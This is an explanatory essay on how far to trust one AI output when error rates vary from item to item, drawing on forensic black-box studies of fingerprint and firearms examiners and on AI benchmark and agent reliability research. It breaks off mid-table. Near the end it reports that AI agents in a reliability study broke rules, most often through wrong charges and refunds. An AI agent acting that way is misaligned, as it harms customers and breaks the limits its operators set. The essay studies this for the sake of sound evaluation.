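# Judging AI outputs whose error rates vary unpredictably from item to item

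## Why an average error rate does not say how far to trust one output

Validation means finding out how often a method gives right answers before anyone relies on it. Researchers usually validate an AI system by giving it a set of questions, comparing its answers with the correct ones and publishing the percentage it got right. That percentage describes the whole set, but a doctor reading one summary or a judge weighing one piece of evidence needs to know whether that particular output is right. If a system answers 95% of questions correctly and nobody can tell which answers are wrong, the percentage does little to help the doctor or judge decide.

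An *item* is one case given to a system or a human examiner, such as a question, a task or a pair of bullets to compare. The *overseer* is whoever must decide whether to rely on an output, such as a user, an auditor, a laboratory, a regulator or a judge. The *ground truth* is the correct answer to an item, which the people running a test have to know. It is often less reliable than the name suggests. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament by topic, and counted a label as right when it matched the human coders' choice, though coders make mistakes too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier checkers had found faults in them, such as wrong reference answers.

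The *aggregate error rate* is the share of wrong answers over a whole set of items. The *item-level error probability*, written e(x), is the chance that a given system errs on one particular item x, over repeated runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, and e(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If a tester puts n items to the system, once each, the aggregate error rate to expect is

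(e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ)) / n,

which is simply the mean of e(x) over the items tested. The rate that the tester actually observes will scatter around this mean by luck, and a longer test shrinks the scatter. But a longer test does not show how e(x) varies from item to item. Suppose e(x) is 0.01 on half the items and 0.09 on the other half. The aggregate rate is 5%, no item has an error probability of 5%, and a user who brings only the harder sort of item faces nearly twice the published figure.

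Testers can estimate e(x) where they know the ground truth. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and computed a success rate per task. One minus that rate is a crude estimate of e(x). The system gets an item with e(x) = 0.05 right in all five runs about 77% of the time, and the estimate is then zero, the same as for an item on which the system never fails.

### Three systems, each 95% accurate

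Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not show whether an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks or fails unpredictably at the same rate, and that people can take over the tasks it gets wrong only in the first case. A third possibility, worse for the overseer, is that the agent fails on a fixed set of tasks that nobody can identify. Three imaginary systems show the difference.

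System A always fails on a recognisable 5% of items, such as those with a handwritten table, and never fails on the rest. System B fails at random on 5% of runs, whatever the item. Like A, System C always fails on a fixed 5% of items, but those items have no recognisable feature in common.

| System | e(x) | Items on which one of two runs is right and the other wrong | Error after sending recognisable failures to people | Error after a majority vote of three runs |
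|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on a recognisable 5% of items, 0 elsewhere | none | 0% on the items the system keeps | 5% |
| B | 0.05 on every item | 9.5% | 5% | about 0.7% |
| C | 1 on an unrecognisable 5% of items, 0 elsewhere | none | 5% | 5% |

The 0.7% figure for system B is the probability that at least two of three runs fail, making the vote wrong, which is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. This calculation assumes that the runs fail independently. System C's runs do not, because every run on a bad item gives a wrong answer, so adding more runs would not help.

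A and C have the same values of e(x) and differ only in what the overseer knows, so even a complete description of how a system behaves would leave out part of what matters for trust. An overseer who has a single output from B or C, and knows nothing more about it, should put the chance of error at 5% in either case. But B's uncertainty comes from the system, and more runs reduce it, while C's comes entirely from the overseer not knowing which items are bad. If a thousand people ask the same question, about fifty of them get a wrong answer from B, whereas either all of them or none of them get one from C. C would also score perfectly on a consistency check.

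Real systems are mixtures. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, run four times on 200 questions for agents that operate a scientific simulator, got 20% of the items wrong every time and flipped between right and wrong on 59%. Four failures in a row do not prove that e(x) is 1, since an item with e(x) = 0.7 fails four times running about a quarter of the time. But errors of C's kind certainly exist. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew fifty answers per question from gpt-4.1 on a graduate-level science test. Where at least 80% of those answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That model dates from 2025 and newer ones have long overtaken it, so the 48% is no guide to current systems. The mechanism does carry over, because a model can repeat an answer when every run passes through the same misconception.

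### The reference-class problem

In actual use, the overseer does not know the ground truth and so cannot measure e(x) for the item. Rerunning the model shows how often it gives each answer, but not which answer is right. The overseer has to estimate e(x) from the error rates on similar items, and it is hard to decide which items count as similar.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model, in Portuguese, about the dose of a drug for a child. In tests, the model erred on 2% of questions about drugs, 9% of questions about children and 5% of questions in Portuguese. The pharmacist's question belongs to all three classes, so even if each rate is correct for its class, the pharmacist has three different estimates of the chance that the answer is wrong. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference-class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data alone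 don't determine which class to use.

Narrower classes, such as Portuguese questions about children's doses, match the item more closely but contain fewer tested items. If the system gets all n tested items in a class right, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is 3% for a hundred items, 26% for ten and 63% for three. The class that fits the item perfectly contains only that item, so it provides no test results for the overseer to use. A theory of why the model fails could justify one class over another, for instance if engineers knew that language makes no difference to the model's arithmetic. But somebody would have to test that theory, again on classes of items.

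The problem is easier for an overseer who handles thousands of items. Suppose one method predicts errors by topic and another by language, and both fit the test results so far but disagree about many new items. The overseer can collect the items for which the topic-based method predicts a markedly higher error rate, establish the truth for a good sample of them and count the errors. The two methods predict different averages for that group, so the count must contradict at least one of them. Repeating this reduces large disagreements, but it doesn't help with the pharmacist's single question or with system C. For system A, somebody has found the reference class with an error rate of 100%, whereas every class that anyone can describe for system C has the same 5% error rate.

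### Why forensic science is a useful comparison

Courts have long faced this problem with human experts. A fingerprint or firearms examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with one from a suspect's finger or gun, and judges by trained eye whether the two share a source. No rule fixes which features count or how much similarity is enough, so an outsider cannot retrace the judgement step by step. Nor can examiners be scored on their casework, because the truth rarely comes out afterwards. Someone overseeing a language model is in much the same position. They can read the model's fluent reasons, but they have no dependable view of the process behind them and seldom have an answer key.

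The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) is one of two American reports that set the terms of the forensic debate. It concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently, and with high certainty, connect evidence to a specific person or source. It also noted that not all fingerprint evidence is equally good, because its value depends on the quality of the print left at the scene. A single error rate for "fingerprints" therefore averages e(x) over clear prints and smudges.

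Seven years later, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists and engineers, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). President Obama had asked the panel what more science could do to make forensic evidence sound. PCAST described the examiner's mind as a "black box" and argued that, because nobody can inspect it directly, the only way to validate a subjective method is a *black-box study*. In such a study, many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors.

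Neither experience nor a clean record can replace such a study. PCAST gives the example of a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the error rate was "one per every 11 million cases", because the bureau had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That calculation is valid only if every mistake was discovered, and the FBI's later tests suggested a rate of roughly one in several hundred. A company that estimates its model's error rate from user complaints likewise assumes that users notice and report every error.

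PCAST then distinguished two kinds of validity. *Foundational validity* requires researchers to have shown by experiment that a method is repeatable (one examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. *Validity as applied* requires that the examiner in a particular case has shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, actually used it that way in this case, and claims no more than the evidence supports. PCAST defined the two kinds to match two clauses of the federal rule on expert testimony. The distinction applies fairly directly to AI. A good benchmark score is evidence that a kind of system can do a kind of task, but it doesn't establish that this version, with this prompt, was fit for this item.

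Validity as applied includes a requirement that examiners show the samples in the studies are relevant to the case at hand, so that an error rate for a smudged print comes from prints of comparable quality. Meeting this requirement means choosing the reference class carefully, which is sensible but does not produce e(x). PCAST acknowledged that for some methods researchers may only be able to estimate a false positive rate (the rate of declaring a match between samples from different sources) averaged across samples.

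Alex Biedermann, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, is sceptical of such averages. In *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann argues that a medical test kit works in the clinic under nearly the conditions of its validation study, whereas crime-scene traces vary wildly and each examiner is a separate black box. A single figure for all examiners makes the poor ones look better than they are and the good ones look worse. Yet Biedermann also accepts the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler's point that without any error data, a court could not even tell whether one technique is generally better than another, and that an average can serve as a starting point to adjust for the examiner and the item. Both points seem right, and how much each matters depends on which of the three systems is being judged. System B's average needs no adjusting, while system A's is wrong for every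 item. In firearms work even the starting point is disputed, since Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* that examiners' error rates, collective and individual, remain unknown.

### Where the comparison is weak

A tester can give a model the same item fifty times, as Ding did, and the model won't remember earlier runs unless someone gives it a memory of them. If the ground truth is known, the tester can then measure e(x), the model's error rate on that item. This is hardly possible with human examiners, who remember the item, get tired and have other work to do.

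Models can also be copied exactly. PCAST wanted every examiner tested separately because accuracy differs from one to the next, but a test of one copy of a model holds for all copies that run in the same way. A second examiner may catch the first one's mistake, but a second copy of system C never will, because the copies share the same blind spots. Running in the same way is a strict condition, since changing the prompt can have some of the same effect as changing the examiner. Yorke ran one model in eight reasonable set-ups, with different prompts and answer formats. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up.

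An examiner may practise for decades, so a careful study of one can inform many cases, but developers replace AI models within months, and a study can easily outlast the model it describes. Sometimes nobody knows exactly which model was tested. The runs in Ding's main experiment have no record of the exact model version, and it can no longer be recovered. Yorke called the model by a general name, which the provider can reassign to a newer version, and repeated part of the test five months after the original runs. Any difference between the two rounds could come from the set-up or from a change in the model, and the two causes cannot be separated from the data.

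## How a black-box study is run and what the main ones found

After the FBI misidentified a fingerprint in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid bombing, a review committee at its laboratory recommended testing how often fingerprint examiners get the right answer. The resulting test was the first on a large scale. For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Researchers who study firearms examiners later adopted much of the design.

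### From making the pairs to counting the errors

Researchers first make pairs of specimens whose origins they know. Ulery's team used 356 latent prints, the accidental and often smudged kind that people leave on objects, from 165 fingers of 21 people. They combined these with 484 reference prints to make 520 same-source and 224 different-source pairs. The FBI and the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory later ran a firearms study together. Their team collected bullets and cartridge cases (the metal shells that a pistol ejects) from 28,250 test shots (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*). They used barcodes to track which gun had fired each specimen.

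Researchers then choose how hard the pairs should be, which strongly affects the error rate, because prints with nothing in common are easy to tell apart. For their different-source pairs, Ulery's team searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for reference prints that looked like the latent print but came from someone else. Monson and colleagues mostly used pistols with parts made one after another, which can carry similar tool marks, and steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass. They suggest that their error rates may be an upper bound for real casework. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) instead chose ordinary conditions, with 28 pistols that had been in use among the general public and a common type of ammunition.

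The examiners are mostly volunteers. Nobody can list all American fingerprint examiners, so Ulery and colleagues could not draw a representative sample. In the FBI/Ames study, 256 firearms examiners expressed interest and 173 took part. The researchers turned away the FBI's own examiners to avoid a conflict of interest.

Each examiner gets a different selection of pairs. In the FBI/Ames study, a packet held 15 sets of bullets and 15 of cartridge cases, each with one questioned specimen and two from a single known gun. The share of same-source sets varied between 20% and 46%, so examiners could not guess the next answer by tallying their earlier ones. To keep the answers secret, one group dealt with the examiners and knew nothing about the specimens, while another prepared and scored the packets and never learned the examiners' names (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy, Repeatability,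 and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, an earlier account of the same study).

A fingerprint examiner first decides whether the latent print is good enough to use, and then reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Firearms examiners choose between identification, elimination and three grades of inconclusive. The researchers compare these answers with the ground truth and work out two rates:

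false positive rate = different-source pairs called a match / all different-source pairs compared

false negative rate = same-source pairs called a non-match / all same-source pairs compared

In the FBI/Ames study, examiners comparing bullets wrongly called 20 of 2,842 different-source sets a match (0.7%) and wrongly eliminated 41 of 1,405 same-source sets (2.9%). The totals include inconclusive answers, and leaving them out would raise both rates.

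A single error rate would hide the difference between false positives and false negatives. Ulery's examiners made 6 false positives and 450 false negatives in 10,052 comparisons of usable prints, an overall error rate of 4.5%. But their false positive rate was 0.1% and their false negative rate was 7.5%. The overall rate would also rise if the researchers included a larger share of same-source pairs, even if the examiners performed exactly as before.

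### Why each comparison should stand alone

Many older firearms studies used a *closed-set* design instead of separate pairs. An examiner might get fifteen questioned bullets, plus reference bullets from ten guns, and have to assign each questioned bullet to a gun. The right gun is always among the ten, so an examiner can score perfectly by picking the closest match every time, even when the resemblance is poor. That habit would be dangerous in casework, because the police may have seized the wrong gun, and the closest match would then be false.

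Examiners can also work out some answers in a set from others. If an examiner decides that bullets A and B came from the same gun, then bullet C must match both or neither. Comparing every pair among ten bullets gives 45 answers, but many of them follow from the others, so the set contains less data than 45 independent comparisons would. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a military laboratory that later helped pay for a better study, compared the exercise to a Sudoku.

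PCAST examined four closed-set studies, in which examiners gave 10,205 correct assignments, 23 inconclusives and 2 false positives. It compared them with what it called the Miami-Dade study, where two of the fifteen questioned samples came from a gun missing from the reference set. On those two samples, examiners made 4 false positives in 192 definite answers, or 2.1%. PCAST concluded that closed-set studies understate the false positive rate by a factor of about 100.

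That figure is probably too high, because the two rates measure slightly different things. The 2.1% comes only from samples with no right gun to find, and a closed set has no such samples. In a 2021 statement rejecting much of PCAST's report, the US Department of Justice instead divided all 11 wrong identifications in the Miami-Dade study by all 2,745 identifications and got 0.4%. The same calculation for the closed sets gives 0.02%, so the gap shrinks to about twentyfold, and some of what remains may come from differences between the guns. Closed sets are still a poor way to measure an error rate, since they might hide nineteen errors in twenty.

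The Department still defends closed sets, on three grounds. The studies used consecutively made guns, which are harder to tell apart than most guns in casework. Several had more questioned samples than reference ones, so examiners could not deduce the last few answers. In real cases, evidence does arrive in groups. A committee on forensic standards had already put that last argument to PCAST, which replied in an addendum to its report (PCAST, 2017) that examiners in court link ammunition to one specific gun, and that a sorting exercise does not test whether they can do that accurately. The reply is persuasive about false positives, because only a test in which some of the guns are missing from the reference set gives examiners a proper chance to make the mistake that could convict an innocent person.

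Even when the pairs are separate, the answers are not fully independent, because one examiner judges many pairs, many examiners judge the same pair, and examiners often share their training. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) reanalysed Ulery's data, accounting for these links, and found similar error rates but much wider margins of uncertainty.

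### Results of the four main studies

With partial funding from the Defense Forensic Science Center, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) at the Ames Laboratory ran the first firearms study to use separate pairs. They used 25 new Ruger pistols and sent 218 examiners 15 problems each. Each problem consisted of one questioned cartridge case and three from a known gun. Every examiner received five same-source and ten different-source problems, and PCAST remarked that the split should ideally have varied. Guyll and colleagues did vary it, giving each of their 228 examiners eight comparisons, three to five of them same-source.

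The table gives the raw rates, with inconclusive answers included in the denominator. It covers only the first round of the FBI/Ames study, because later rounds reused the same sets to test whether examiners agreed with their own earlier answers and with each other.

| Study | Examiners | Material | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 169 | Fingerprints | 6 of 4,083 (0.1%) | 450 of 5,969 (7.5%) |
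| Baldwin and colleagues | 218 | Cartridge cases | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 0.4% |
| Monson and colleagues | 173 | Bullets | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Monson and colleagues | 173 | Cartridge cases | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) | 25 of 1,420 (1.8%) |
| Guyll and colleagues | 228 | Cartridge cases | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 1 of 911 (0.1%) |

For cartridge cases, the three false positive rates are within a factor of two of each other, which is close agreement for studies with different guns and examiners. The false negative rates differ about sixteenfold. Chance could explain part of this difference, because the examiners in Guyll's study made only one such error and a second would have doubled the rate. The steel ammunition and consecutively made guns in the FBI/Ames study probably explain some of the rest. All the firearms rates also depend on how one scores inconclusive answers, which examiners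 gave for at least a third of different-source comparisons in each study.

Fingerprint examiners made far more false negatives than false positives. Ulery and colleagues note that examiners' culture treats false positives as the more serious mistake, which may help explain the difference. The study design Ulery and colleagues introduced is still in use. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe a newer study in which 156 examiners received 100 pairs each.

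### Whether only black-box studies will do

PCAST thought that only black-box studies could validate a method that rests on human judgement. The firearms examiners' professional association, for example, tells them to declare a match when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as the examiner being convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely. PCAST called this circular. Examiners had also put much effort into showing that every gun leaves unique marks, but even if that is true, people may not be able to tell the marks apart.

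PCAST also set conditions for the studies. They should include many examiners and samples like those in real cases, and keep the answers from everyone in contact with the examiners. The researchers should fix their analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data, and separate groups should reach similar results. In 2016 PCAST found only one firearms study good enough, by Baldwin and colleagues, and it wanted at least two. The FBI/Ames study and the one by Guyll and colleagues have since added to the count, although Cuellar and colleagues reject all of them. The condition about having no stake raises doubts about two of the four main studies, because FBI laboratory staff helped design and write up both the fingerprint study and the FBI/Ames one. PCAST nevertheless called the fingerprint study excellent.

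The Department of Justice accepts that each condition is reasonable by itself but objects to making the whole set compulsory. The international standard for testing laboratories requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary" for the intended use, and lets the laboratory design the tests. American drug regulators, whom PCAST had cited as a model, describe their own guidance as non-binding. The Department prefers to consider the studies together, reasoning that studies with different weaknesses can support each other. It lists about twenty firearms studies of various designs and reports false positive rates from 0% to just over 1%, though its own appendix gives 1.7% for one of them.

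Pooling evidence in this way works if the studies have different weaknesses. If many of them are closed sets, their results are biased in the same direction, and adding more makes a low error rate look more certain without making it more accurate. Another problem is that the Department says error rates from black-box studies cannot be applied to other examiners, laboratories and cases, yet it treats the pooled rate as a good indicator of the method's accuracy. It does make a strong point that a court needs to know the risk of error in the case at hand, which no study's average supplies.

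The two sides are closer than they sound, because they mainly disagree over which tests to believe. PCAST said in 2017 that some forensic organisations thought validity could be shown without testing, but that none of them had named another way to show it. The twenty studies on the Department's list are tests in which researchers counted wrong answers.

Scurich, Faigman and Albright (2023), in *Scientific guidelines for evaluating the validity of forensic feature-comparison methods*, ask for more than error counts. They propose four guidelines, modelled on those that epidemiologists use to judge whether something causes a disease:

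- There should be a plausible account of why the method works.
- The research should be soundly designed, so that it measures what it is meant to measure and its results hold outside the test.
- Other researchers should be able to repeat the work and get the same results.
- There should be a valid way to reason from results about groups to a statement about an individual case.

The guidelines are not meant as a checklist with a pass mark. A black-box study can do well on design and repetition without explaining why the method works, and without that explanation nobody can say when it is likely to stop working. The last guideline restates the reference-class problem, which even a perfect set of error counts would not solve.

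### An AI benchmark as a black-box study

A benchmark for AI models has most of the same parts as a black-box study. The questions replace the pairs, the model replaces the examiner, and the tester compares answers with a key without looking at how the model reached them. PCAST's conditions also apply fairly well. The examiner must not have access to the answers, so the questions must not have been in the model's training data. The tester must have no stake in the outcome, which rules out a company testing its own product and publishing the score. The analysis must be fixed in advance, which rules out trying several prompts and reporting the best result.

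Multiple-choice questions are closed sets, meaning the right answer is always among the options. A model that can rule out three of four options therefore gets the question right even if it can't solve it. A tester can measure how much this affects scores by removing the right option from some questions and adding "none of these", much as the Miami-Dade researchers left a gun out of the reference set.

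The biggest difference between bullet studies and most AI benchmarks is how the ground truth is established. In a bullet study, the researchers know the correct answers because they fired the gun themselves. They can still make mistakes in the packing, but Chumbley and colleagues could rescan the barcodes whenever an examiner's answer looked wrong. Some AI tests work the same way, as when a tester plants a bug in a program and so knows where it is. For most benchmarks, however, a person worked out the answer key, so it may contain errors.

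Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of questions and the key is wrong on 3%, with no connection between the two. The model's correct answers to the badly keyed questions will count as errors, so its measured error rate will be about 4%, and roughly three quarters of the answers marked wrong will be right. If the model were wrong on 30% of questions, hardly anyone would notice the key's mistakes.

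In 2024, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues began work on "platinum" benchmarks to try to fix errors in the answer keys. They ran several leading models on questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and inspected by hand the questions on which a model disagreed with the key. They corrected or removed the faulty questions. The models of that time still made some real mistakes, even on primary-school arithmetic, and errors in the keys had made those mistakes hard to see.

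A strong model's answers may be more accurate than the answer key, and on a short test a couple of mistakes in the key are enough to distort the result. Suppose a model gets 49 of 50 difficult questions right, but the key is wrong on two of those 49. The test will show three errors instead of one, an error rate of 6% instead of 2%, until somebody rechecks the human solutions in the key.

Checking only the disagreements can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked right. If the model and whoever wrote the key share a misconception, their answers agree and nobody looks at the question again. This kind of checking can therefore only lower the measured error rate. A tester who also rechecks a random sample of the answers marked right can estimate how many of those are wrong. This takes more work, since most of the rechecked answers will be correct, and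 it needs checkers who see neither the key nor the model's answer.

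## How much error varies between items, examiners and repeated runs

Even with a perfect answer key, an error rate does not show what caused the errors. A fingerprint examiner may get a pair wrong because the print is smudged, because the examiner is generally careless, because this examiner struggles with this kind of print, or because of a one-off lapse. These causes need different remedies. Testers can tell them apart only if they give the same items to several examiners, and to the same examiner more than once.

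### Splitting the variation into four parts

Score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the score Y. Let P be the chance that a given examiner or model gets a given item right, so that P = 1 − e(x). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, splits the variance of Y (a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average) into four parts:

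Var(Y) = V(examiner) + V(item) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

V(examiner) is the variance of the examiners' average success rates, and V(item) is the variance of the items' average success rates. V(interaction) is the remaining variation in P, as when one examiner is unusually bad at one kind of print. V(noise) is the average of P(1 − P), and it measures how much results vary between runs under the same conditions. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and zero when an examiner always or never gets the item right.

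If twenty AI models together get 5% of answers wrong, the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 whatever the pattern of errors. The pattern determines how much of that variance comes from each source.

| Which answers are wrong | Part that contains all the variance | What would reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model is always wrong and the other nineteen are always right | Examiner (here, the model) | Dropping the bad model |
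| All twenty models fail on the same 5% of items | Item | Sending those items to people, if anyone can recognise them |
| Each model fails on its own 5% of items, with no overlap | Interaction | Asking several different models |
| Every model fails at random on 5% of runs | Noise | Running the same model several times |

To measure V(item), a tester has to give each item to many examiners, and to measure V(examiner), the tester has to give each examiner many items. To separate interaction from noise, the tester also needs each examiner to answer the same item several times. With only one answer, the estimate of P is either 0 or 1, and the tester can't tell a lucky guess from a special talent for that item. GPT-5.1 flipped between right and wrong on 59% of the simulator questions described earlier, so testers can't safely assume that noise is small on questions marked simply right or wrong.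 Stanford AIMS Lab does expect little noise on such questions, because most models answer them the same way every time.

Repeated answers are easier to get from a model than from people. In the later rounds of the FBI/Ames firearms study, the researchers sent some packets back to the same examiner, with at least one other packet in between to disguise the repeat, and sent others to a different examiner. According to *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), only 105 examiners stayed long enough to contribute.

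Fingerprint examiners took a similar retest in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012). The researchers gave 72 examiners from the 2011 study 25 pairs each that they had judged about seven months before, without telling them they had seen the pairs. The examiners repeated 30% of their false negatives, and the researchers estimated that a different examiner would make the same false negative 19% of the time. The average false negative rate in this group was 8.8%. So when one examiner has wrongly excluded a pair, a colleague is about twice as likely as average to make the same error, and the same examiner is more than three times as likely to repeat it.

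These three figures give a rough split of the variance. If m is the average error rate, r the chance that the same examiner repeats an error, and s the chance that another examiner makes it, then noise accounts for (1 − r)/(1 − m) of the variance and items for (s − m)/(1 − m), or about 77% and 11%. The remaining 12% comes from examiners and interaction together. That share is probably a little low, because the team retested at most five false negatives per examiner and so under-represented the worst examiners. Still, most of these false negatives were more like system B's errors than system C's, and the same examiner would have caught about 70% of them on a second look.

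False positives are harder to attribute to the item, the examiner or variation between runs, because there were only six. More than twenty examiners judged each of the six pairs and only one made the mistake on each, so none of the pairs misled examiners in general. The team retested four of these errors, and the examiners repeated none of them. But with only four retests, a true repeat rate as high as 53% would still produce that result one time in twenty.

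### Ability minus difficulty

Raw scores can mislead when examiners judge different items, as they did in all the main forensic studies. Designers of school and university exams have the same problem when candidates sit different papers, and they deal with it using *item response models*. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each examiner an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a right answer at

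P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

When an examiner's ability equals a pair's difficulty, the examiner has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose Ann has an ability of 3 and Bob an ability of 2. On an easy pair of prints with a difficulty of −1, Ann is right 98% of the time and Bob 95%. On a hard pair with a difficulty of 2, Ann is right 73% of the time and Bob 50%. If half of Ann's pairs are hard and only a tenth of Bob's are, Ann will score about 86% and Bob about 91%, although Ann is better at both kinds. The model can correct for this as long as enough pairs go to more than one examiner.

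Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fitted the Rasch model to the FBI's 2011 fingerprint data, treating inconclusive answers as missing. Estimated ability varied substantially even among examiners with raw scores between 94% and 96%. Some had received harder pairs, and some had given a definite answer more often.

The team then fitted a larger model that follows an examiner's decisions in order: whether the latent print is usable, whether the pair contains enough information, which way the evidence points, and whether it is strong enough for a definite conclusion. Each step has its own ability and difficulty values. "Ability" here means a tendency to decide one way, not skill. At the first step, values ranged from about −10 to 20 for items and from about −6 to 6 for examiners. Luby and colleagues concluded that many responses depend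 more on the item than on the examiner's habits. At one extreme, every examiner who saw a certain print judged it unusable.

This result is compatible with the large share of noise in the retest because the two analyses concern different things. The print largely determines whether examiners can reach a conclusion, but chance plays a large part in wrong exclusions. Items are not as important in every forensic field. Luby and Kadane (2025) found in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* that differences between examiners mattered much more for inconclusive answers about bullets than about fingerprints.

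The Rasch model also leaves out interaction between examiners and items. Under the model, if one pair is harder than another for Ann, it must be harder for Bob too. Adding a term for each combination of examiner and item removes this restriction, but estimating these terms also requires repeated answers.

### What makes a firearms comparison hard

Even pistols of the same model differ in how clearly they mark the ammunition they fire. The FBI/Ames study used 27 Beretta pistols of one model, and examiners rated each comparison as easy, average or hard. Cuellar and colleagues found that the share of same-source cartridge-case comparisons rated hard ranged from 0% for one pistol to 62% for another.

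The answers varied as well as the ratings, which are only opinions. Depending on the pistol, examiners identified between 60% and 97% of the same-source cartridge cases and eliminated between 26% and 86% of the different-source ones. Errors were rare in this study, so nearly all the other answers must have been inconclusive.

Cuellar and colleagues also draw on an experiment by Mattijssen and colleagues (2020), which was well suited to measuring V(item) because all 77 examiners judged the same pairs. For the 38 same-source pairs, each from a different Glock pistol, correct identifications ranged from 45% of conclusive answers on the worst pair to 100% on some others. With 77 answers per pair, chance would shift a pair's figure by about 11 percentage points either way, or somewhat more if many answers were inconclusive, which is too little to explain this range. For 22 different-source pairs,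 correct exclusions ranged from 40% to 100%. The task was deliberately difficult and examiners saw only images of one type of mark, so the results are weak evidence of error rates in casework, but they do show how much error can depend on the pair. Cuellar and colleagues argue that published margins of error are far too narrow because they ignore this variation.

Two bullets fired from the same gun can also differ in how clearly they are marked. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two copies of the same proficiency test, with bullets fired from the same guns. A reviewer judged that the marks were clear enough for definite conclusions in one copy but not in the other, so examiners who took the same test had faced different items.

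In the Bullet Black Box study, which the research company Noblis ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons. The study examined several sources of difficulty at once by using various guns, two broad types of ammunition, and bullets that ranged from intact to fragments. The Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mostly of experienced firearms examiners, then reviewed the results in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025).

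The gun, the ammunition and the damage to the bullet all affected the answers. Bullets from Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels have smoothly curved grooves, produced far more inconclusive answers than bullets from conventional barrels, and damaged bullets produced more than intact ones. Nearly all the false negatives came from comparing a hollow-point bullet with a fully jacketed one, without test shots from a known gun. All the false positives involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves.

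The Bullet Black Box Working Group strongly warned against quoting a single overall error rate from the study, because it would average over an arbitrary mix of guns, ammunition and damage. If the researchers had used only one easily compared pistol and cartridge, examiners would probably have made many more correct identifications. The group also considered the study too small to give precise rates for any particular combination. A laboratory can therefore use the results to learn which comparisons need extra care, but not to find the error rate for a specific type, such as a damaged hollow-point bullet from a Glock.

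Examiners differed as much as guns did. Two of the 49 made more than half of the false positives, and three made nearly half of the false negatives. Monson and colleagues also found that a limited number of examiners made most of the errors in the FBI/Ames study. A laboratory that found its few weak examiners could remove many errors at once, as in the first row of the table of twenty models. Independent checking should also help, since a second examiner never repeated a false positive in the Bullet Black Box study. But only one to four examiners saw each set of bullets, so there were few chances for a repeat.

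### Repeated runs of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, from which they kept 26 sound tasks. They turned off the random choice of words in models that allowed it. Answers still varied, which the team attributes to small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic.

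They divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured twelve quantities in all.

| Dimension | What the team measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task gave the same result, followed similar steps and used similar resources | Results varied a lot for every model; agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
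| Robustness | How far accuracy fell when tools failed, data formats changed or someone reworded the instructions | Little harm from failures and format changes; large differences between models on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate and separated successes from failures | The match improved in recent models; the separation improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA |
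| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how much harm this could do | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

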